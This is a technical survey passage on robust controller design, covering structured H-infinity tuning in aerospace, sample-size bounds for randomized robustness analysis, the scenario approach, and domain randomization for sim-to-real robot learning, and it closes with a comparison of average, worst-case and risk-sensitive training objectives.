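Falcoz and colleagues explain why Airbus used H-infinity control only occasionally. The controllers were often too large for the flight computer, and simplifying them afterward could degrade their performance. Choosing the weights required a specialist, and project deadlines were often short. Many engineers preferred to tune a familiar controller by brute-force search.

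Structured H-infinity tuning, which Pierre Apkarian and Dominikus Noll helped to establish with a paper in 2006, starts with the controller that the engineers want to use. This can be a PID controller with a filter. The only unknowns are its numerical settings, collected in a vector x, and the problem is

minimize over x: the largest of ‖T₁(x)‖∞, ‖T₂(x)‖∞, …, ‖T_N(x)‖∞

Each T is a weighted closed-loop transfer function for one requirement on one model of the plant.

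For example, a plant g/(s+1) might have a gain g anywhere from 0.5 to 2 and a controller with only an integral term, whose gain is K_I. A larger K_I removes the effect of a constant load faster. If the sensitivity must never exceed 2, K_I can be at most 1.40, a limit set by the plant with g = 2. A technician can still read and change this single setting, but the computer chose its value for the worst plant in the set.

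Fixing the controller's structure in advance makes the optimization harder. The two Riccati equations no longer apply, and the problem is usually not convex. The quantity to minimize also has sharp corners where one plant or frequency replaces another as the worst. For the balancing robot with a between 1.2 and 1.8, the worst factor by which the tilt changes per step is the larger of |1.2 + k| and |1.8 + k|. This is smallest at k = −1.5, where the two are equal and the slope is undefined. Nonsmooth optimization algorithms handle such corners by looking for changes that reduce all the nearly worst cases together, but they find only a local optimum. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues warn that repeated runs may give different controllers, which is awkward for a gain schedule, and they add constraints to limit the differences.

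Falcoz and colleagues describe a fixed controller for a Eurostar E3000 telecommunications satellite, with four second-order filters in series and 20 adjustable parameters per axis. The design data include more than 1,000 plant models with different solar panel angles and worst-case parameter errors. Airbus engineers also used structured tuning to redesign the Rosetta probe's orbit controller before the probe reached its comet in 2014, because its thrusters had weakened during ten years in space. They sent the new controller to the probe as a software patch.

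In *Structured H-Infinity Control Based on Classical Control Parameters*, Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues chose weights for which the optimizer returned the same gains that Vega had used on a real flight. This gives engineers a trusted starting point from which to change one requirement at a time, though it doesn't prove that H-infinity tuning produces a better rocket. The German and Japanese space agencies are studying the method for the descent of reusable rockets (Sagliano, Tsukamoto and colleagues, *Robust Control for Reusable Rockets via Structured H∞ Synthesis*).

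When engineers tune a controller on a finite list of models, they do not get the guarantee that an upper bound on μ provides for the plants between those models.

### Margins and certification

Engineers usually specify gain margins in decibels (dB), where 6 dB is a factor of 2. The traditional US military figures for flight control are 6 dB and 45 degrees of phase in the normal range of speeds. Airbus's satellite designers ask for 6 dB and 30 degrees, and Falcoz and colleagues obtain both by keeping the peak of the sensitivity below 2. The launcher benchmark of Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues requires margins of only 1 dB at low frequencies and 3 dB at high ones, and the loop must also tolerate an extra delay of 50 milliseconds. These smaller margins must hold at every instant of the ascent, for three payloads, and with more than 20 uncertain parameters already set to worst-case combinations.

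On stability margins for civil airliners, Junnarkar and colleagues cite Part 25 of the US regulations. Many of its requirements describe how the aircraft must behave; for instance, short-period pitching oscillations must be heavily damped. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on how to demonstrate compliance. Engineers typically calculate margins throughout the flight envelope, run the flight software with real actuators on a ground rig, and confirm the results in simulators and test flights. According to Samad and colleagues, this work can take longer in commercial aviation than designing the controller.

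Stability margins describe a linear loop at one fixed flight condition. To account for actuator limits, gusts and a changing gain schedule, manufacturers run Monte Carlo simulations, flying a detailed nonlinear model many times with randomly drawn masses, winds and sensor errors. The criteria for automatic landing are stated as probabilities. For example, an aircraft may touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway in no more than about one landing in a million.

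Random draws can easily miss a rare but dangerous combination of parameter values. In *Nonlinear Structured H∞ Controllers for Parameter-Dependent Uncertain Systems*, Biannic, Roos and Lesprier (2017) therefore search directly for the worst cases when designing a controller for aircraft landing. They add each case to the design models and retune the controller.

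## Random sampling of plants in control design, 1990 to 2009

Aerospace companies check finished controllers on randomly drawn plants. From the late 1980s, some researchers built a theory of robustness on this kind of sampling. They estimated what share of the plants in the uncertainty set is unstable, rather than proving that none is. They did this because computing μ exactly is NP-hard, while a computer can draw random plants about as easily with thirty uncertain parameters as with three. Roboticists began using the same kind of sampling for training nearly thirty years later.

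### Stochastic robustness

In 1989 Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, described a simple way to estimate the probability that a control system is unstable. The engineer chooses a probability distribution for the plant's uncertain parameters, draws a value for each, and computes the eigenvalues of the closed loop to see whether it is stable. After many draws, the fraction that were unstable is the estimate. The parameters may enter the equations in any way, and their distribution may have any shape.

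They tried this on Doyle's LQG counterexample with both gains set to 4, the value that d and f approach as q and σ go to zero. The loop is then stable for an input gain m between 0.924 and 1.0625. When they drew m uniformly from 0.875 to 1.0625, the estimated probability of instability was 0.27, close to the exact value of 0.263. With a normal distribution centered on the same interval and a standard deviation of half its width, the estimate was 0.48. The controller and the plant's equations were the same in both cases, so a probability of instability can be interpreted only if the engineer states the distribution.

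An estimate from random draws is uncertain, so Ryan and Stengel, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* (1990), add a confidence interval based on the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of failures in independent draws. Their example is a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters, most of which vary by up to 25% either way. None of 50,000 random arms was unstable. In 1.47% of them, some eigenvalues lay outside the region chosen for fast and well-damped motion, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.36% to 1.58%. Simulating the arm's movement takes more computation, and they simulated only 500 arms. Of these, 18.4% broke the limits on the response, with a much wider interval, from 15.1% to 22.1%.

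If none of 50,000 randomly drawn arms is unstable, the engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of instability is below 0.006%, but can't conclude that it is zero. Ryan and Stengel also tested all 16,384 combinations of extreme parameter values and again found no unstable arm, though intermediate values could still produce one.

They then repeated the draws for different values of R, the weight on control effort in the LQR cost function, which was already a simple form of design by sampling. The probability that the motion would decay too slowly had a local minimum near R = 0.001. A smaller R gives higher gains, which move the nominal eigenvalues further into the stable region but also make the eigenvalues vary more when the parameters differ from their nominal values.

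Stengel and Ryan brought the method to a leading control journal with *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (1991). Ryan later published under the name Ray. Ray and Stengel studied three linear-quadratic controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings in *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*. In *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* (1993), they returned to the robot arm with a controller designed by loop transfer recovery.

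### How many plants to draw

Stengel and Ryan believed that the number of random draws needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has ten billion points. By their reckoning, 10,000 random draws over those ten parameters were no better than a grid with fewer than three values per parameter.

This was far too pessimistic for estimating a probability. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived explicit sample sizes in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (1997). Bai, Tempo and Fu gave formulas for two questions in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (1998). In both formulas, ε is the accuracy and 1 − δ is the confidence.

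To estimate the probability of failure to within ε, the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 72,544. The observed fraction of failures then differs from the true probability by more than 0.01 in at most one in a million repetitions of the whole experiment.

To find a cost that at most a fraction ε of the plants exceeds, the engineer takes the highest cost among

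N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

draws, which is only 1,375 for the same ε and δ. The proof is short. Rank all plants by cost and mark off the worst 1%. Each draw misses that group with probability 0.99, so N draws all miss it with probability 0.99ᴺ, which falls below one in a million at N = 1,375. If at least one draw lands in the group, at most 1% of the plants cost more than the highest cost observed.

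Neither formula contains the number of uncertain parameters. Each draw sets all of them at once, and the simulation gives a single result, such as stable or unstable. The formulas use only these results. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. Extra parameters may make each simulation slower, but they don't increase the number of simulations needed.

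However, 1% of the plants can be a large region. If ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, a box that spans 63% of each parameter's range contains only 1% of the plants. Bai and colleagues warn that the worst performance found by sampling may be far better than the true worst case. If the worst plant lies well inside the set, a random draw has a one in ten billion chance of matching it to within 5% of the range in all ten parameters. The number of draws needed to find the worst case by random sampling grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

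An example from the same paper shows both the strength and the weakness of sampling. Bai and colleagues consider a polynomial with four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. They draw 4,603 sets of parameters and find every one stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. If every plant must be stable, the box around the nominal values can't extend beyond ±0.01, which makes its volume 6.25 million times smaller. But the polynomial has a root at zero whenever the first parameter is exactly 0.01, whatever the other three are. This boundary of instability is a surface with zero volume inside the sampled box, so a random draw has zero probability of landing on it.

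Ruling out rare failures takes many samples. To show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that a controller fails on at most one plant in a million, an engineer needs to test it on 13.8 million randomly drawn plants without a single failure.

### Vidyasagar's average-performance design

These sample sizes hold for a controller the engineer chose before drawing the plants. If the engineer tries many controllers on the same plants and keeps one that passes, it may have passed by luck. For a finite list of candidates, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, bound the chance of this by adding up the chance of a lucky pass for each candidate. With a million candidates, 2,750 plants are enough to ensure, with the same confidence as before, that every controller that passes on all of them fails on at most 1% of plants. That is only twice the number for one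 controller, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

A controller with continuously adjustable gains belongs to an infinite family, so this sum no longer works. Mathukumalli Vidyasagar turned to statistical learning theory, which bounds how many patterns of success and failure a family can produce on a given number of samples. For many families, the number of patterns grows slowly enough that, for every controller in the family at once, the average cost over the sampled plants is close to the true average. The controller that does best on the samples is then nearly the best on the whole distribution.

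*Randamized Algorithms for Robust Controller Synthesis Using Statistical Learning Theory* (Hara and Vidyasagar, 2000) argues that many robust control problems amount to choosing controller parameters that minimize an expected cost. *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory* (Vidyasagar, 2001) proposes random sampling to solve such problems approximately, most of the time. The designer chooses a controller K to minimize the expected value of the cost C(K, θ) over plants θ drawn from a distribution D, which is also the objective of domain randomization. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that robust control researchers posed the problem first, under names such as stochastic or average robust control.

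| Part of the problem | Vidyasagar's design | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Controller K | Usually a fixed structure with a modest number of parameters | Usually a neural network |
| Plant θ | Uncertain parameters of a control model | Parameters of a simulator |
| Distribution D | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance, fitted to data, or changed during training |
| Cost C | A control specification or performance measure | The negative of the return, usually over a finite episode |
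| Sampled plants | One batch, with its size set by a bound | Usually new plants throughout training |
| Result | An average cost close to the minimum, with stated accuracy and confidence | A policy and its test scores |

In their earlier paper on sample efficiency, Fujinami and colleagues say their approach differs from Vidyasagar's in its distribution, which they fit to experiments on the plant. The row on sampled plants follows *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026), which contrasts drawing new samples at each training episode with the fixed samples of earlier methods.

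In both methods, these sample-size bounds require a cost with a known range, but the LQR cost of an unstable loop is infinite. A designer can replace the cost C with C/(1 + C), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for an unstable loop. The designer can then minimize the average even if the loop is unstable for some plants, as is also possible with finite training episodes.

Learning-theory bounds also tend to be very conservative, and Alamo and colleagues note that they grow at least in proportion to the number of design variables. This can make them useless in practice for a neural network with many thousands of weights. A less demanding approach is to design the controller by any method and then test it on fresh plants. If the first candidate fails, the designer changes it and draws a new test set, which must be slightly larger because each further attempt is another chance to pass by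 luck. With the accuracy and confidence used above, one such rule requires 1,432 plants for the first test and 2,353 for the hundredth. The same calculation applies to a policy from reinforcement learning, as long as the test plants were not used in its training.

If no controller works for every plant, a test that allows no failures may keep rejecting candidates, even some that fail on far fewer than 1% of plants. Alamo and colleagues therefore allowed more failures as the test set grew.

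### The scenario approach

In 2006 Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published a design method that aims at nearly all plants instead of the average. It draws N plants θ₁, …, θ_N and solves

minimize cᵀx subject to f(x, θᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here x contains the n design variables, cᵀx is the quantity to minimize, and f(x, θ) ≤ 0 is the requirement on plant θ. The function f must be convex in x for each fixed θ, so if two designs meet the requirement, every design between them does too. The function may depend on θ in any way.

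The gains that stabilize a plant often don't form a convex set, but a change of variables can help. Take the plant dx/dt = A(θ)x + B(θ)u, where x is now the state, with the controller u = Kx. Writing K = YX⁻¹ turns the stability condition into the linear matrix inequality

AX + XAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ < 0

where X is positive definite. With three state variables and one input, X has six free entries and Y has three. Adding an upper bound on the cost, which the program minimizes, makes ten design variables. The disadvantage is that a single X, and therefore a single Lyapunov function, has to work for all the sampled plants, which makes the design conservative.

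A result that Campi and Simone Garatti published in 2008 gives the sample size. The design violates the requirement on more than a fraction ε of all plants with probability at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to n − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i plants out of N. This is the chance of fewer than n failures in N draws if each draw fails with probability ε. With one design variable, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the designer again needs 1,375 plants for the accuracy and confidence used above. With ten variables, the number is about 3,260. Alamo and colleagues give a formula that is easier to use,

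N ≥ (1.58/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n − 1)

which yields 3,610 plants. An older version with 2 in place of 1.58 yields more than 4,500.

These numbers are so small because the design problem is convex. In a convex program with n variables, at most n of the constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. So at most ten of the 3,260 plants determine the design, and checking it against the others is much like testing it on new plants. Without convexity, removing almost any of the sampled plants might change the solution, and the formula would no longer apply.

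The balancing robot is an example with one design variable, the gain k. Suppose a is uniform between 1.2 and 1.8, and the designer wants the smallest push that at least halves the tilt at every step. The exact worst-case answer is k = −1.3. The scenario program sets k to 0.5 minus the largest a among the 1,375 sampled plants, which is on average 0.0004 below 1.8. The resulting gain of about −1.2996 fails the requirement on roughly 0.07% of plants, well below the guaranteed limit of 1%. On those plants the tilt still shrinks to just over half at each step, so the failure is harmless. The theorem limits how often the requirement fails but not how badly, so in another problem a failure might mean a crash.

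The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the design has probability at least 1 − ε of meeting the requirement on a new plant drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover plants outside that distribution, such as a robot with a = 2.2 or an unmodelled delay.

By 2008 engineers could use some of these methods without working through the proofs. *RACT*, by Tremba, Calafiore and colleagues, describes a MATLAB package that tests systems with structured uncertainty on random draws of that uncertainty and designs controllers using linear matrix inequalities.

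### The dispute over risk

Worst-case methods nevertheless remained dominant, according to Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*. They attribute this to a common belief that a probabilistic design is riskier because it knowingly allows failure on a few plants, while a worst-case design works for all of them. They answer that a worst-case design is guaranteed to work only for the plants in its uncertainty set, and they prove that for any controller in a broad class, some parameter value outside the set makes the loop unstable. They also suspect that designers sometimes choose the set to suit what a controller can handle.

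Their main example is the plant q/(s − p), where p and q are independent and normally distributed, p with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and q with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The uncertainty set allows each to deviate from its mean by up to 17, which covers 91% of the probability. The controller 30/(s + 10) stabilizes every plant in the set. A constant gain of 2 fails on about 0.02% of the set's area, so a worst-case designer would reject it. But over the full distribution, the first controller fails to stabilize the plant 2.3% of the time, and the constant gain 0.02% of the time. In another case with different numbers, the ratio between the two risks is about 22,000.

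The example proves that a controller with a guarantee on a set can be riskier than one without. It is weaker evidence against worst-case design, because 30/(s + 10) is a poor choice of controller. A constant gain of 3 also stabilizes every plant in the set, and its probability of instability over the full distribution is about 0.005%, compared with 0.02% for the gain of 2. These figures also depend on the assumed distribution. The 0.02% comes from plants more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean in the relevant combination of parameters, where engineers rarely have enough data to know whether a normal distribution is right.

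Bai and colleagues, who favor sampling, had already conceded that a probability of failure is meaningless without a reason for choosing the distribution. An engineer could obtain any answer from 0, with all the probability on good plants, to 1, with all of it on bad ones. They defend the uniform distribution when the engineer knows only a parameter's limits. They prove that, for cost functions that vary smoothly enough, no other distribution in a broad class needs fewer draws to come close to the true worst case. That is a good reason to search with uniform draws, but it doesn't show that real plants are uniformly distributed.

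How much this matters depends on the application. A disk drive manufacturer can measure thousands of drives, estimate their distribution, and decide whether a failure rate of 1% is acceptable. An engineer with a single spacecraft has no such data, and a guarantee that holds for 99% of randomly drawn spacecraft might not hold for the real one.

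## Domain randomization in robotics since 2017

Most robotics laboratories have only one robot or a few, so they can't measure how robots vary. Domain randomization still uses a probability distribution, which represents the engineer's uncertainty about the robot and keeps the learning algorithm from relying on details of a single simulator.

Domain randomization was in use before it had that name. In their review, Muratore and colleagues trace it to 1995, when Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and then ran the resulting controllers on a real robot. Recent methods mostly change the simulator's physical parameters directly.

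### The training loop

1. The engineer chooses which parameters to vary and gives each one a range, often around a measured or published value.
2. At the start of an episode, the program draws a value for every parameter and sets up a simulator with those values.
3. The policy controls the simulated robot until the episode ends, and the program records the observations, actions and rewards.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average return over many such episodes, and the program goes back to step 2.
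5. When the average stops improving, the engineer runs the policy on the real robot. If it fails, the engineer changes the ranges or the simulator and trains again.

The algorithms in step 4 usually try small random variations of the policy's actions. A second network, the critic, predicts the return, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward actions with higher predicted returns than the current ones. The robot needs the critic only during training, when the program has access to the parameters it has drawn, so engineers can give the critic those values even though no sensor on the real robot could supply them.

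Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few parameters that matter. The length of a pendulum is crucial to a controller that balances it, whereas the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no effect. A short list helps because the engineer has to find a sensible range for each parameter. Muratore and colleagues also argue that the work of estimating the average grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but the sample-size formulas of the 1990s show that this is not true of random draws.

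Most programs keep the parameters fixed within an episode. The review finds no rigorous justification for this, but there are practical reasons. For example, if a program resized the cubes in a simulated stack at every time step, the cubes would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move by itself. Random pushes don't cause this problem and can change at every step.

The hardware test in step 5 is usually small. An engineer needs 299 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The experiments below used between 10 and 40 trials per policy.

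### From camera images to physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the method to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using crude computer-generated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 photographs of real objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm that used these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Conventional planning software chose the arm's movements, so the experiment tested a learned sensor but not a learned controller.

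In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a controller for a robot arm that had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the height of the table. They also added sensor noise and set the time between actions to 0.04 seconds plus a random delay, which averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds depending on the episode. Training used about 100 million time steps, equivalent to about 46 days of robot time, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in about eight hours.

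The reward was −1 at every step until the puck reached the target. An episode in which the puck never reached it provided almost no information, so the program also replayed episodes with the target changed to a place the puck had reached.

Peng and colleagues then tested several versions on the real arm. The counts here follow from their published success rates.

| Policy | Successes on the real arm |
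|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Memory, link masses fixed | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Memory, puck friction fixed | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Memory, time between actions fixed | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| No memory, but given the last 8 states and actions | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| No memory, everything randomized | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0 of 10 |

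The policy trained without randomization had no memory, so it is best compared with the randomized policy that also had none. They succeeded in 0 of 10 and 8 of 12 trials, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit of memory is less certain. The randomized policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, but if memory made no difference, a gap this large between the two randomized policies would still appear about one time in ten. The best policy also succeeded 91% of the time when the experimenters attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, a change that was not in its training.

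No fixed gain stabilizes the balancing robot for every value of a from 0 to 3. In theory, a policy that remembers its last state and push can do so, because it can calculate a after one step from x(1) = a x(0) + u(0). It can then choose u(1) = −a x(1), which brings the robot upright at the next step. In practice, noise and unmodelled dynamics make the estimate of a less accurate. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it learned what to remember during training.

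### OpenAI's robot hand, 2018 and 2019

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, worked with a much harder plant, a humanoid hand with 24 joints. They trained it to turn a block to one random orientation after another without dropping it. Tendons move the real fingers and the contact surfaces deform, but their simulator applied torques directly to the joints and treated every body as rigid. They calibrated the simulator first and varied its parameters less than Peng and colleagues, who had done little calibration.

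| Parameter | Arm pushing a puck | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.25 to 4 times default | 0.5 to 1.5 times default |
| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times default | 0.3 to 3 times default |
| Controller or actuator gain | 0.5 to 2 times default | 0.75 to 1.5 times default |
| Friction | Puck: coefficient from 0.1 to 5 | All surfaces: 0.7 to 1.3 times default |

To stand in for effects that the simulator left out, they added delays, play in the motors, and small random forces on the block. The cameras that track markers on the hand sometimes lose one, so the simulation occasionally froze a marker. They also withheld readings from sensors they couldn't simulate well, such as the fingertip pressure sensors, which react to air pressure and temperature as well as to touch. A pool of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour.

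The usual score for this task is the number of target orientations the hand reaches in a row, each to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). *DeXtreme* (2022), a later project on the same task, points out that each further success is harder because the fingers have to keep hold of the object throughout. OpenAI ran ten trials per policy on the real hand and stopped a trial after 50 successes. The median was 13 with motion-capture cameras tracking the block, and 11.5 with a vision network and ordinary cameras. Without any randomization the median was 0.

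Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same kind of hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, so the hand's task was purely physical. The training introduced automatic domain randomization, in which the program sets the range of each parameter, widening it step by step until the policy's return drops too far.

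The ranges from this method describe what the policy can handle but give no information about the real hand. A fixed gain for the balancing robot can cover values of a that span at most 2, so the program would stop widening the range near that width whether the real a was 1.5 or 5. Chen and colleagues had suspected that robust control designers chose uncertainty sets in a similar way.

In ten trials, the best policy completed at least half of the full sequence of moves six times and the whole sequence twice. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges never got halfway. For these trials, the cube contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Akkaya and colleagues had also improved the simulator's tendons, recalibrated its joints and put more rubber on the fingertips. They report that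 the better simulator significantly improved performance by itself, so randomization was not the only reason for the progress from the block to the cube.

As of 2026, the training loop used in these experiments is standard for robots that learn in simulation, and common toolkits such as NVIDIA's Isaac Lab include functions for randomizing masses, friction and pushes. Graphics processors now run thousands of randomized simulators in parallel and have largely replaced the kind of processor cluster that OpenAI used.

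### How far a policy overfits its simulators

A policy trained on a limited number of simulators looks better on them than it does over the whole distribution. Suppose a is uniform between 1.2 and 1.8, and the cost of a gain k is (a + k)², the square of the tilt that remains after one step from x = 1. The best gain over the whole distribution is −1.5, with an average cost of 0.03. If a designer draws only two values of a and picks the best gain for them, the cost will average 0.015 on those two values but 0.045 over the whole distribution.

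Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, study both errors. Let J(θ) be the expected return of a policy with weights θ over the whole distribution, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average return on n sampled simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where both maxima are over θ. This measures how much the best score on the samples exceeds the best that any policy can really achieve. It is never negative. The optimality gap of a candidate policy θ_c is max J(θ) − J(θ_c), the return that the candidate gives up compared with the best policy. For the balancing robot, both are 0.015 on average with two draws and 0.0003 with a hundred.

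Nobody can compute the gap for a neural network, so Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit and use it to decide when to stop training. Their program trains a candidate policy on initially five simulators. It then draws 20 new sets of simulators and trains a reference policy on each set. It compares the candidate with each reference on the set that reference trained on, giving both the same starting positions and sensor noise. If each reference is the best policy for its own set, the average difference overstates the gap, because the candidate did not train on those sets. In the balancing example, a candidate and references trained on two draws each give an estimate of 0.03 for a gap of 0.015. The program resamples the measured differences 1,000 times to get an approximate 95% upper limit on their mean. If this limit is above a chosen threshold, the program trains a new candidate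 on more simulators.

They tested this on a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and on a cart that balances a pole. An episode has 2,000 steps on the plate and up to 2,500 on the cart, with at most one point per step. With thresholds of 50 and 60 points, the final limits were 46 and 55. The policies worked on the real machines in most trials. Policies trained on a single nominal simulator failed in 38 of 40 trials on the plate and in all 10 on the cart.

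This is the closest the field has to a stopping rule with a bound, but the bound depends on the references being good. Each reference starts from the candidate's weights, and reinforcement learning may get stuck at a poor solution. If all the references stay near the same poor solution, the gap looks small. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, since every round trains 21 policies.

Even a correct bound limits only the average loss over the distribution, so the loss on a particular robot may be larger. The bound is also relative to the best available policy, which may itself be bad if the ranges are too wide for any policy to handle. Testing on fresh plants, as Alamo and colleagues do, measures the policy's absolute failure rate. Neither the bound nor this test covers a real robot that lies outside the distribution, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee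 that the robot lies inside it.

### Randomization distributions and uncertainty sets

A randomization distribution usually covers a finite list of parameters that the engineer has thought of. In the first section, averaging over a from 1.2 to 1.8 gave the balancing robot a gain of −1.154. If the real robot has a = 1.5 and its measurements arrive one step late, that gain makes the swings grow by 7% a step. Drawing more values of a would not reveal this. Adding the delay to the list fixes the problem, because any gain between −1 and −0.8 keeps the robot stable for the whole range of a, with or without the delay. An H-infinity uncertainty set doesn't need such a list, because its weight also covers effects that nobody has identified.

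However, the simulator can include effects that the linear theory handles badly. The robot hand's fingers make and break contact, its motors have play, and its joints hit their limits. An engineer might be able to cover these effects with a large enough uncertainty around a linear model, but the resulting controller would perform much worse. In a simulator, a programmer can add each effect with a few lines of code and a range of values to sample from.

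A distribution also assigns weights to parameter values, which an uncertainty set does not. Peng and colleagues sampled joint damping uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.2 to 20 times the default, so half of their simulated joints had more than twice the default damping. Training on average return favors a policy that works well on such joints. The weights are useful if they reflect knowledge of the robot, but often, as here, they follow from a convenient choice of scale.

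A good training score doesn't prove that a policy works across the whole range of parameters, because training can cover only a tiny part of a large parameter space. With 95 parameters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways for each to be in the upper or lower half of its range, and the arm trained on about a million episodes. The network may well generalize to the other combinations, but nobody has proved that it does. An average score also doesn't show which robots the policy fails on. The policy that Peng and colleagues trained without randomization succeeded in 51% of trials on randomized simulators but never on the one real arm.

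### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018), Harish Venkataraman and Peter Seiler asked whether a learning algorithm would find the fragile controller of Doyle's LQG counterexample. They converted the plant to discrete time with 0.1-second steps and used the severe case with q = σ = 1000. The optimal LQG controller is then unstable if the motor gain rises by 0.07% or falls by 2%.

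The policy was a small linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable numbers. The algorithm started from 30,000 random settings of those numbers, took 100 steps toward higher average reward from each, and kept the best result. It didn't use the formulas for LQG. A real learning program would have to estimate the reward from simulations, but Venkataraman and Seiler calculated it exactly to save time. Their experiment therefore shows what happens with unlimited data, so too few samples can't explain the fragility.

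The best policy's cost was 8.3% above the optimum. The policy tolerated motor gains only between 0.963 and 1.011 times the design value, and phase errors of only a third of a degree. These margins were slightly wider than those of LQG, but this is not a strength of the algorithm, since a longer search would have brought the policy closer to the fragile optimum.

An engineer might try to make the policy more robust by shaking the simulated plant harder. As Doyle's note had shown, this shrinks the margins in his example. The balancing robot shows why noise is a poor substitute for varying the model. With noise of variance W at each step, the average of x² + u² is

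W(1 + k²) / (1 − (a + k)²)

W multiplies the cost of every gain by the same number, so the best gain is −1.087 however strong the noise is. Averaging over different values of a changes the best gain to −1.154. Noise acts from outside the loop, whereas an error in the motor gain multiplies the controller's own output and can grow with each pass through the loop.

In Doyle's plant, stronger process noise raises the best controller's filter gain, which makes the loop more sensitive to an error in the motor gain.

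Venkataraman and Seiler then varied the model instead. During training they multiplied the input by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly from a range of ±10%, ±20%, ±30% or ±40%, and ran the search 20 times at each level. The average disk margin rose with the size of the variation, and so did the cost. An engineer can therefore widen the range of δ to trade performance for robustness. They offered no theory for predicting the margin from the range.

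Peng and colleagues' success rate fell from 89% to 25% when they trained without sensor noise. This only seems to conflict with the point above, because sensor noise and process noise have opposite effects on a controller. A policy with perfect measurements can react sharply to every small change in them without harming its performance, and noisy measurements discourage this. In Doyle's example, more sensor noise lowers the filter gain and widens the margins somewhat. The real arm also had noisy sensors, so adding noise made the simulator more accurate.

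In a second example, Venkataraman and Seiler used a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped bending motion ten times as fast. The policy had too few internal states to reproduce the LQG controller. In 25 runs without input variation, the cost was between 4% and 18% above the optimum. The disk margin, which is the factor by which the gain may rise or fall with some phase error also allowed, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. The average reward hardly distinguished a policy that a 1.3% gain error might destabilize from one that could tolerate 31%. Random input gains again raised both the margin and the cost.

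## Worst-case, average and risk-sensitive training objectives

Venkataraman and Seiler made their policies more robust by varying the simulator. An engineer can also keep the same simulators and change the quantity that training minimizes.

### Four objectives and ten simulators

Let C be the cost of a policy in a randomly drawn simulator. Four common objectives are:

- the average, E[C]
- the worst case, the largest C in any simulator
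- the mean of C over the worst fraction ε of simulators, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR)
- the exponential or risk-sensitive cost, (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

In the last formula, θ is a positive number that the designer chooses. It is unrelated to the plant parameters that earlier sections called θ.

Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators and two policies. Policy A has a cost of 1 in nine of the simulators and 20 in the tenth, while policy B has a cost of 4 in all ten.

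| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.9 | 4 | A |
| Worst case | 20 | 4 | B |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 10.5 | 4 | B |
| Exponential, θ = 0.01 | 3.07 | 4 | A |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 5.50 | 4 | B |

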